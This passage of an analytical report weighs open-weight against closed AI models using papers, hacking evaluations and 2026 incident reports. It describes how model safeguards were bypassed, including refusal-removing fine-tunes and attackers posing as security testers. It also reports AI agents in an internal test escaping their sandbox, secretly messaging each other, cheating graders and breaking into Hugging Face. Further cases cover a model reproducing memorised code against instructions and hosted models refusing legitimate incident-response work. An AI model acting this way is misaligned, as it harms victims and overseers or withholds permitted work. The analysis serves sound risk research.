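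Their attack on the models with real scientific subjects was much smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens from each removed subject and went over them up to 200 times. O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 150 million tokens, nearly 300 times as much text, and went over them twice. Roland and colleagues say their test represents a limited attacker, and that a better-equipped one should be able to recover some of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

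The models tested ranged from 50 million to five billion parameters, and the larger ones were more resistant. This is encouraging, but part of the improvement comes from the design of the test. The larger models were trained on more text, while the amount of text used in the attack stayed the same. The attack text was equivalent to about 22% of the text on that subject that the smallest model would otherwise have been trained on, compared with about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker could gather more text for a larger model.

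Five billion parameters is also far fewer than the 753 billion of GLM-5.2. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later stages of training would preserve the separation between modules. They measure how well a model predicts text about a subject, which is related to how well it can help someone use that knowledge but isn't the same thing. If a dangerous skill overlaps too much with a useful one, the two can't be neatly separated into different modules.

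### Locking abilities inside published weights

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that leaves the restricted abilities in the published file but locks them with a secret key. The key specifies how to rearrange about 5% of the weights. Without it, the model runs normally but can't use the locked abilities.

El Feghali and colleagues built models with 180 million and 650 million parameters, and locked harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge behind a key. The smaller model learned 400 invented facts about fictional people, and could recall all of them with the key but none without it. The larger model learned Spanish in its locked form, while its public form didn't improve. The researchers report that the lock resists attempts to extract the abilities by fine-tuning or with only part of the key. Training can cost as little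 as 5% more than usual.

Approved users could then run the full model on their own computers, which would suit a laboratory with confidential data. But deleting the knowledge is safer than locking it, since every downloaded copy contains the locked knowledge. If one approved user leaked the key, anyone could unlock those copies, and the developer couldn't change the lock on them.

### What a passed test means

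One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but an unsuccessful attack shows only that the method didn't work with the amount of text and compute used. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their tests give a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve, and Qi and colleagues showed that rerunning the same attack can easily change the result.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, like those made for household safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer therefore knows roughly what the safe is good for, though the rating is no guarantee that nobody can open it. A similar claim for a model would give the kinds of tampering tried, the amount of text and compute used, and how much ability the model lost. The number of training steps alone isn't enough, because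 a step can involve a few examples or hundreds.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard, because people who run their own copy of a model can tamper with it without retraining it, using fewer resources. TamperBench includes one such attack, but its 2026 results are about refusals, so they don't show how filtered models would perform.

Such tests are still rare for the strongest models. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. In its July statement, Anthropic said that modular training may be a promising way to make open-weight models safer. If the mandatory testing Anthropic wants is to cover such safeguards, someone has to decide how strong the attack should be, because a model could pass with half a million tokens of attack text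 and fail with 150 million.

### Repairing closed models

Safeguards on closed models fail too. Users find prompts that get past refusals and filters, and Qi and colleagues note that customers can train away a closed model's refusals if its developer sells fine-tuning. But the developer can repair the model or withdraw it. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have replaced every copy of its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

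Suppose somebody finds a new way around a closed model's safeguards every month, and the developer takes a week to fix each one (these figures are invented). Attackers can then misuse the model about a quarter of the time. With an open-weight model, the first method that works keeps working on every existing copy. The closed model's advantage is smaller if its developer is slow to notice the problem, and a fix doesn't remove answers that attackers have already obtained.

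Filtering could also make closed models safer, because a prompt that gets past the refusals can't bring out knowledge the model lacks. A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, which is filtering's main weakness but could be useful in a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave dangerous biology out of a model's training and let the model look it up in a separate database only when it is working for trusted users. A company can restrict access to a database on its own servers, but it can't stop the owner of a downloaded model from supplying the same documents.

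## Tests of what models add to an attacker's abilities

A downloaded model that refuses nothing is dangerous only if its help is useful to an attacker. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much a model improves a person's success at a task. Measuring uplift directly requires a trial with people, which is slow and expensive, so most of the evidence comes from tests of models on their own.

### Questions, tasks and trials

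Question tests cost the least. Testers ask a model, for example, why a cell culture might have died, and grade the answer. The score measures what the model knows, but not whether anyone could act on it. In a task benchmark, the model works alone with tools on something that resembles part of an attack, such as breaking into a simulated network. In an uplift trial, testers randomly divide people into two groups, give one group a model, and compare how many in each succeed.

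Only the trial shows what people can do without the model, so the benchmark can't show how much the model adds to their abilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model working alone completes 30% of the hacking tasks in a benchmark. A novice who could do 1% of them unaided would gain 29 percentage points by handing the tasks to the model, while an expert who could already do 60% might gain five.

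Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, criticises pre-release risk assessments for routinely leaving the attacker vague. Zhang wants testers to specify in advance the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A test result for a lone amateur working over a weekend is very weak evidence of what a state laboratory could do in five years.

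Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic said that despite extensive tests, it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

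Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how harmful others could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on relevant tasks. For hacking, they trained it on puzzles like those used in security competitions. They had OpenAI's own training methods and far more expertise than most attackers.

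They then compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with other companies' open-weight models. The tuned model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it might slightly increase the biological capabilities available, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

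The models' biology scores were close. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and that DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

The comparison with DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models is better evidence of marginal risk than the comparison with o3, because anyone could already download those models. People could only use o3 through OpenAI's servers, with its filters and monitoring in place. If those safeguards work, o3 helps an attacker much less than its score alone would indicate, and a slightly weaker open-weight model could add a lot.

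OpenAI was also judging its own product, and the launch depended on the result. Its "worst case" from August 2025 covers only the training methods and tools available that summer, but people can keep combining gpt-oss with better ones.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Some argue that biology takes practical skill that people can't get from reading, a claim that has to be tested in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports such a test, run from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use AI models or to rely on the internet alone, then had them attempt laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of constructing a virus. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, so they could not pick the most striking outcome afterwards.

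The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core series of tasks. About four people (5.2%) did so in the group with models, and about five (6.6%) in the internet group. Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. But the group with models did better on four of the five tasks, and the largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

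That range includes a moderate handicap and more than a doubling. The estimate for the main outcome is even less precise, because so few people in either group finished. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives a 95% range from nine percentage points worse with a model to six points better. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

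The trial is good evidence that a mid-2025 model could not turn most novices into competent virologists over a summer, but it is weak evidence against a smaller effect, which could matter if many people tried.

Trials done entirely on a computer have had very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without models on written and computational problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The novices with models were about four times as accurate. Models working alone often did even better, which suggests that the novices weren't making full use of them. The difference from the laboratory result is what one would expect if hands-on skill is a real obstacle. It also means that a high score on biology questions is a poor guide to what an amateur could make.

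A laboratory trial leaves out other obstacles. The participants had a workplace and supplies, whereas an attacker would have to get both without attracting attention. But a determined attacker might keep trying for years after a volunteer had stopped. If trained biologists are the greater danger, novices may also be the wrong people to study. Without another trial, we can't assume that a null result from 2025 applies to the models of late 2026.

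### Hacking tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Hacking is easier to test than biology because real hacking also happens on computers. A tester can let a model carry out nearly a whole attack without harming anyone.

In July 2026, a few days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the British and American institutes tested the model together. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. One was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine for running web pages' code. The other was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had used to test GLM-5.2.

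Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target on ExploitBench, but it scored 32% because the test gives credit for partial progress. Two models with similar scores may therefore differ in whether they can finish an attack. On the network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. This shows that it can finish the attack, but the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%.

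UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, once someone had directed it to do so and given it initial access. They are cautious about claiming more because the simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had deliberately left open.

GLM-5.3 came out a month later and was considerably stronger. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic gave it 410 attempts to exploit the flaws in ExploitBench, and it produced complete working attacks in 50. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, did so in 56. (The counts are in Blanco (2026), *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, on the blog of the hosting company Donweb.) Two equally good models could easily differ by six in 410 by chance. In a second test,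 with 100 tasks from Anthropic's own collection, GLM-5.3 fully took over the target program in 4% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 6%, and GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

CAISI had published its assessment twelve days before Anthropic's. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, and estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American ones. In October the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, each requiring a chain of dependent steps. The model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) compares this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the two sets of scenarios weren't identical.

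| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining full control in ExploitBench (UK AISI and CAISI) | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Most capable models: 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack (UK AISI and CAISI) | GLM-5.2: step 11; Kimi K3: step 17 | Most capable models: step 28.5 |
| Completing the network attack (UK AISI and CAISI) | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 attempts | Best two models: 6 and 7 of 10 |
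| Complete working attacks in ExploitBench (Fasano and colleagues) | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Multi-stage scenarios (AsiaOne) | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, partly different |

GLM-5.3 nearly tied with Mythos Preview, a closed model announced in April, but newer closed models were well ahead. This lag is consistent with CAISI's figure of four months and, roughly, with the six to seven months that Barry found at Epoch AI.

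None of these testers compared people with and without a model, so strictly speaking none of them measured uplift. Fasano and colleagues came closest when they paired GLM-5.3 with a human expert. In one day, with less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Blanco says that Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker. It's hard to say how much the model added without knowing how long the expert would have taken alone, which might have been a week or a month. The model's contribution would be clearer for someone with no training, who could hardly have done the work without it.

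### What the model remembers

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how models can use memorised code in tests based on public software. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the code from memory. A model that remembers the original program can notice what somebody changed, which is much easier than finding a flaw nobody knows about. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code.

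High scores on familiar material warrant caution. Z.ai advertised a score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws. That was higher than the score of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from Epoch AI, reports tests of GLM-5.3 on six versions of the Firefox browser. Mozilla released these versions between September 17 and October 26, after the model's weights were public, so memory can't explain the results. Like many software makers, Mozilla publishes the code of a security fix some time before users receive the update. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version came out and allowed it up to 48 hours to build an attack. It succeeded against all six, for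 about $1,000 each. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer.

Ament and colleagues designed the set-up to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. But they spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment, and few unsophisticated hackers would spend that much. The $1,000 is what an attack costs after someone has done the preparation. It may be the more relevant figure for a criminal group that can reuse its preparation, but the $100,000 is more relevant for a teenager.

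They also spent around $100,000 attacking Chrome and failed. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a newer open-weight model might succeed. But it does show that how well a model can hack depends partly on the target.

### Would the safeguards have stopped anyone?

Fasano and colleagues also tested how easily an attacker could get GLM-5.3 to help. Three simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64%, 92% and 100% of simulated attempts, and none of them worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The 100% figure came from a copy that the team had modified to remove its refusals. The modification worked on the first try, cost about $4,400 in compute, and left the model's abilities almost intact. According to Anthropic, several developers had published similar copies within days of the model's release.

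The contrast with Claude is partly due to the choice to publish the other model's weights. Outsiders can't alter a closed model's weights, so they couldn't have used the third technique on Claude, regardless of how careful Anthropic was. Blanco, citing The Decoder, adds that the simulation didn't run any code. It measured the model's willingness to help, not whether the help would have worked.

Other testers met even less resistance. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the joint test, and Epoch's researchers got no refusals from Z.ai or any other company hosting GLM-5.3. Testers other than Anthropic have therefore also found these safeguards weak, but among these tests, only Anthropic's support the claim that Claude's were so much stronger.

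UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for these comparisons to measure the most the models could do. An attacker using the public versions would have to get past those safeguards, so an open-weight model that is months behind in the table could be more useful to them.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Anthropic sells access to models that compete with Z.ai's, and a report that a free competitor is dangerous could help its business. Others in the debate also have something at stake. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) presents the argument as one between Amodei and Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also warned about open-weight models with strong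 hacking skills.

These interests make little difference to the question of the model's ability. CAISI sells no models, though it belongs to a government that is competing with China. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), on the news site 日本時事新聞. Z.ai itself thought the model capable enough to delay the release of its weights for two weeks.

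People dispute whether publishing such a model does more harm than good. According to the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that advanced tools for defence should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to users approved by a few closed companies. Z.ai also pointed to the safeguards it had added, but the tests give little reason to rely on them. Its argument about defenders is stronger. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model's abilities can also help people secure their systems, but conclude that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do.

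In *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, a post of October 6, Lambert, the researcher who builds open models, argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold associated with Mythos. More than a month after its weights came out, Lambert wrote, there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself in April, with more attacks but no step change in risk. Lambert treated predictions of unprecedented damage as falsifiable and expected them to be wrong.

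How much 39 days without a disaster can show depends on how common the attack is. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model raises the number of successful attacks on power grids from 1 to 1.3 a year. Over 39 days, that adds about 0.03 attacks, so seeing none is what everyone should expect. Now suppose there are 5,000 ransom attacks on companies each year, and the model raises those by 30% too. That would add about 160 attacks to the usual 534 in the same period, and somebody would probably notice. Lambert's observation is therefore some evidence against a large, immediate increase in ordinary attacks, but almost none about rare and severe ones.

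Even a large increase in attacks could take more than 39 days to detect, because criminals need time to build a new tool into their work, victims may not discover a break-in for months, and investigators often can't tell which model, if any, an attacker used. Lambert acknowledged having much to learn about cybersecurity and thought it would take years to learn the true answer.

Lambert (2026) reconsidered this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* on October 30, after a burst of critical flaws in widely used software that some people were calling "Black October". Lambert still largely stood by the earlier post, but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry works. Lambert gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability, but maintained that others had exaggerated.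 One podcast host had said in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

A rise in reported flaws is ambiguous evidence, though. Defenders who use AI to search their own software will also report more flaws, and fixing them limits how long attackers can use them. Lambert took reports that emergency responders were under strain as a sign that the system was working, but the strain could equally be a sign that it is close to its limit.

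In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3's attacks on the most recent versions relied partly on an unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the October 27 release, but a criminal who had found it first would have kept it secret. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attack or defence overall. Their experiment couldn't have shown this, because no defenders were using GLM-5.3 to look for flaws at the same time. They advise software makers to keep fixes private until release, and to release them faster. Firefox and Chrome already issue updates every week, but GLM-5.3's quickest successful attack took 12 hours.

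## Case reports of misuse, refusals and lost access

The hacking tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had no real victims, and the testers could switch off the American models' safeguards when they needed to, which a company under attack can't do. In the summer of 2026, an attack on Hugging Face and a government order to Anthropic showed that people who rely on closed models can suddenly be unable to use them.

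### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in with a malicious dataset that made the company's processing software run the agent's code. It then stole credentials and moved through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. Hugging Face didn't know who had sent the agent or which model it used.

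Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it during an internal test. In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse so that it could find out the most they could do. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out the same month, but a research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible.

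OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller account. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software through a service called Artifactory. They exploited flaws in it to reach the internet and also used it to leave each other messages, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Agents that were stuck searched other companies' systems for solutions. Most of them had already got the right answer by cheating but wrongly believed that the grading software would also check their method, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

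Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seem to be connected with the test. Most of the actions failed, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, but an agent that can try thousands of routes needs only a few to work.

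### Why the defenders used GLM-5.2

Hugging Face staff had more than 17,000 logged events to analyze and first sent them to frontier models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Because the work stayed on those servers, nobody else received the credentials referenced in the logs.

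OpenAI confirmed part of this, writing that Hugging Face had already begun to contain and reconstruct the attack with open-source models when the two companies first spoke. Hugging Face is the only source for the refusals. It didn't name the models at first, but in a later report, quoted by Forlini, it identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". Before that report came out, Soni and Singh asked whether safeguards were hindering security work, and Anthropic did not immediately respond.

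Andrew Ng's team had a similar experience, which makes the account more believable. In *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, Ng describes asking Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of OpenWorker, an open-source agent he helped release. One model stopped early and the other tried to hand the review to a weaker model, so the team switched to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

Supporters of open models made a lot of the case. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that open models let the company work "without asking anyone's permission", according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI, said that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security". In Ng's letter *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the incident is a clear example of open models making defence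 easier. (Delangue's business is built around open models, and Ng has campaigned for them for years.)

I think this is right about the refusals but too generous to GLM-5.2.

Its documented use was to work out what had happened. A monitoring system had already raised the alarm, and Hugging Face removed the attacker by fixing the flaws and rebuilding the affected servers. The company wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Instead, it advised defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need one.

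A closed model could have done the same work if its developer had known who was asking. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the attack, and Anthropic now offers approved defenders a version of its models with safeguards adjusted for incident response. But a company has to get approval before the emergency, and its logs still go to another company's servers. Running a private copy of an open model avoids both problems, but many small companies don't have the hardware and staff to do it.

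For the same reason, attackers like a model that doesn't refuse. Two weeks before the attack began, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past GLM-5.2's safeguards. These discussions suggest interest in the model but don't document an attack.

### What the attack says about closed developers

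The attacking model was closed, and keeping its weights secret did not protect Hugging Face. OpenAI said in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. In August, it dated the alert to July 19, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended, and said that staff made the connection on July 20. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from a conference talk by OpenAI that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. An internal team had noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people handling a related security problem in July didn't grasp what that meant.

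Within days, Anthropic admitted that three of its models, like OpenAI's, had broken into outside organisations, and blamed a misunderstanding with a technical partner (Scroxton, 2026, *Anthropic lost control of Claude in latest AI cyber blunder*). In their July letter, Nvidia, Microsoft and others argued that closed models can fail in ways nobody outside the company can detect. These cases support that argument, although Hugging Face detected the intrusion well before OpenAI did, but couldn't tell where it came from.

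OpenAI was still able to deactivate and encrypt the research model afterwards and restrict access to it, which no developer can do with published weights. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product can make the model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both figures are OpenAI's own, calculated in hindsight. If they are roughly right, the company had effective safeguards but left them off, and people running a downloaded copy can do the same.

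### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A month before the attack, Anthropic's customers lost all access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released on June 9. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected defenders.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

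Most of what is known about the directive's contents comes from Anthropic, because the government had not published it when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it. A US official did confirm that the Commerce Department sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If those results are right, the marginal risk was close to zero. But Anthropic was defending its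 own product, and the government hasn't given its side in comparable detail.

On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what it called "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a stricter filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Hugging Face ran into Fable's refusals about two weeks later. The new filter may have contributed, but nobody has shown that it did, and Opus refused as well.

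While the models were unavailable, nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter's organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, said the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research".

The case is good evidence that a customer can lose a closed model overnight for reasons unrelated to the customer. A hospital or laboratory running its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept working. But people who worry about misuse want somebody to be able to withdraw a model this quickly. If the Amazon researchers had found a way to unlock Mythos 5's full hacking ability, withdrawing the model within hours would have looked like a success. Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases,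 but it objected to the lack of a transparent legal process in this case.

Downloading a model's weights only partly protects users from government restrictions. If the Chinese government restricted exports of new models, people with GLM-5.2 on their servers would keep it but might never get its successors.

### Documented misuse of closed and open models

The most detailed reports of misuse come from companies that sell closed models. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November, it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The hackers got round Claude's refusals partly by claiming to be a security firm doing defensive tests.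 Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the victims.

Reports about open-weight models tend to be vaguer. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since handing routine tasks to AI and using it to develop malicious software. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) says that the groups used DeepSeek and other open models, but that the researchers couldn't always tell which one. The increase might have other causes, such as new orders or more staff. DeepSeek also offers its models as a hosted service, so some of these hackers may never have downloaded the weights. However, the researchers said that hackers like being able to customise DeepSeek's models, which is easier with a downloaded copy.

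In early July 2026, attackers used up to eight AI agents against Taiwan's government for four days. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), citing the Israeli security firm Dream, reports that the agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents. The attackers told the model that this was an authorised security test, much as the hackers using Claude did the year before. They built their tool from two open-source agent frameworks, but such frameworks can run closed models as well as open ones, and Dream couldn't determine which model they used.

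Child-protection bodies have firmer evidence, because offenders share the results. In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, reported that more than 20,000 AI-generated images had been posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal under British law. The foundation warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and make the images offline, where nobody could detect it. This agrees with the assessment by Kapoor and colleagues, who found that open models add considerable risk for sexual images but little for hacking.

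### Why the counts can't be compared

A closed developer has a record of what its customers ask for. If it finds that one of them is a hacker, it can read the whole exchange, ban the account and publish a report. Nobody keeps such a record when a criminal runs a model on their own computer. Lee adds that the Chinese companies behind many popular models don't report criminal use of their products, so even misuse on those companies' servers may never become public.

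Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals use closed models in 1,000 attacks and open-weight models in 1,000 others. If closed developers discover and publish 3% of the first group, and investigators trace 0.2% of the second, the public record will contain 30 cases involving closed models and two involving open-weight models. Someone who counted reports would conclude that closed models were 15 times as dangerous.

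The attack on Hugging Face shows how much identifying a model can depend on its developer's records. Hugging Face had thousands of the attacker's actions to study and still couldn't identify the model. It suggested either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one, but both suggestions were wrong. The public knows which model it was because OpenAI searched its own systems and reported what it found. If a criminal had carried out the same attack with a downloaded model, the model might still be unknown.

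Developers' reports are biased too, because a company chooses which cases to publish, and it looks better when it caught the hacker than when it didn't. Many reports also count attempts that the developer stopped, which did less harm than a successful attack nobody traced. The missing cases don't prove that open-weight models are more dangerous, because nobody knows what percentage of attacks with open models investigators trace. If they trace 0.2%, two traced cases could mean about 1,000 attacks, but if they trace 20%, two cases would mean about ten.

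### What the lack of a traced catastrophe shows

Nobody has publicly traced a catastrophic attack to an open-weight model. For the worst kinds of harm, this is fairly good evidence that none has happened, because an engineered pandemic or a long national power cut would be obvious even if nobody could trace it to a model. It is much weaker evidence about models stronger than those released so far.

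For serious attacks that fall short of catastrophe, the lack of cases traced to open-weight models is weaker evidence that none occurred. As an invented example, suppose people using open-weight models carry out an average of two such attacks a year, independently of one another, and investigators identify the model one time in ten. There is then an 82% chance that investigators trace none of the attacks in a given year. If they could identify the model nine times in ten, that chance would fall to 17%. The attackers in the Taiwan intrusion could have used an open-weight model that investigators did not identify, or they could have used a closed model.

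Early reports can also exaggerate. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described what it considered the first extortion attack run entirely by a language model, and named the attacker JadePuffer. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) pointed out that an unskilled person still directed the model. The attacker had kept no keys to unlock the victim's files and had given no bitcoin address for the ransom.

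## Market and usage data: who gains from open weights

Nobody records what people do with models on their own computers, so ordinary use is as hard to count as misuse. Researchers instead count downloads or look at services that pass customers' requests to many models. By both measures, use of open-weight models has grown very fast, though most of the money still goes to closed models.

### Downloads

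*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. Over that time, people downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times. The Chinese total passed the American one in the summer of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million downloads, nearly twice as many as Meta's Llama. Of the fine-tuned and adapted models that appeared in February 2026, 69% were based on Qwen.

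Any request for a model's files counts as a download in these figures. A test program that fetches the same small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that copies a model once and serves a million customers with it adds one. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than ten billion parameters. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Download counts are therefore a poor guide to how much people use the large models they argue about, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

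### Shares of traffic

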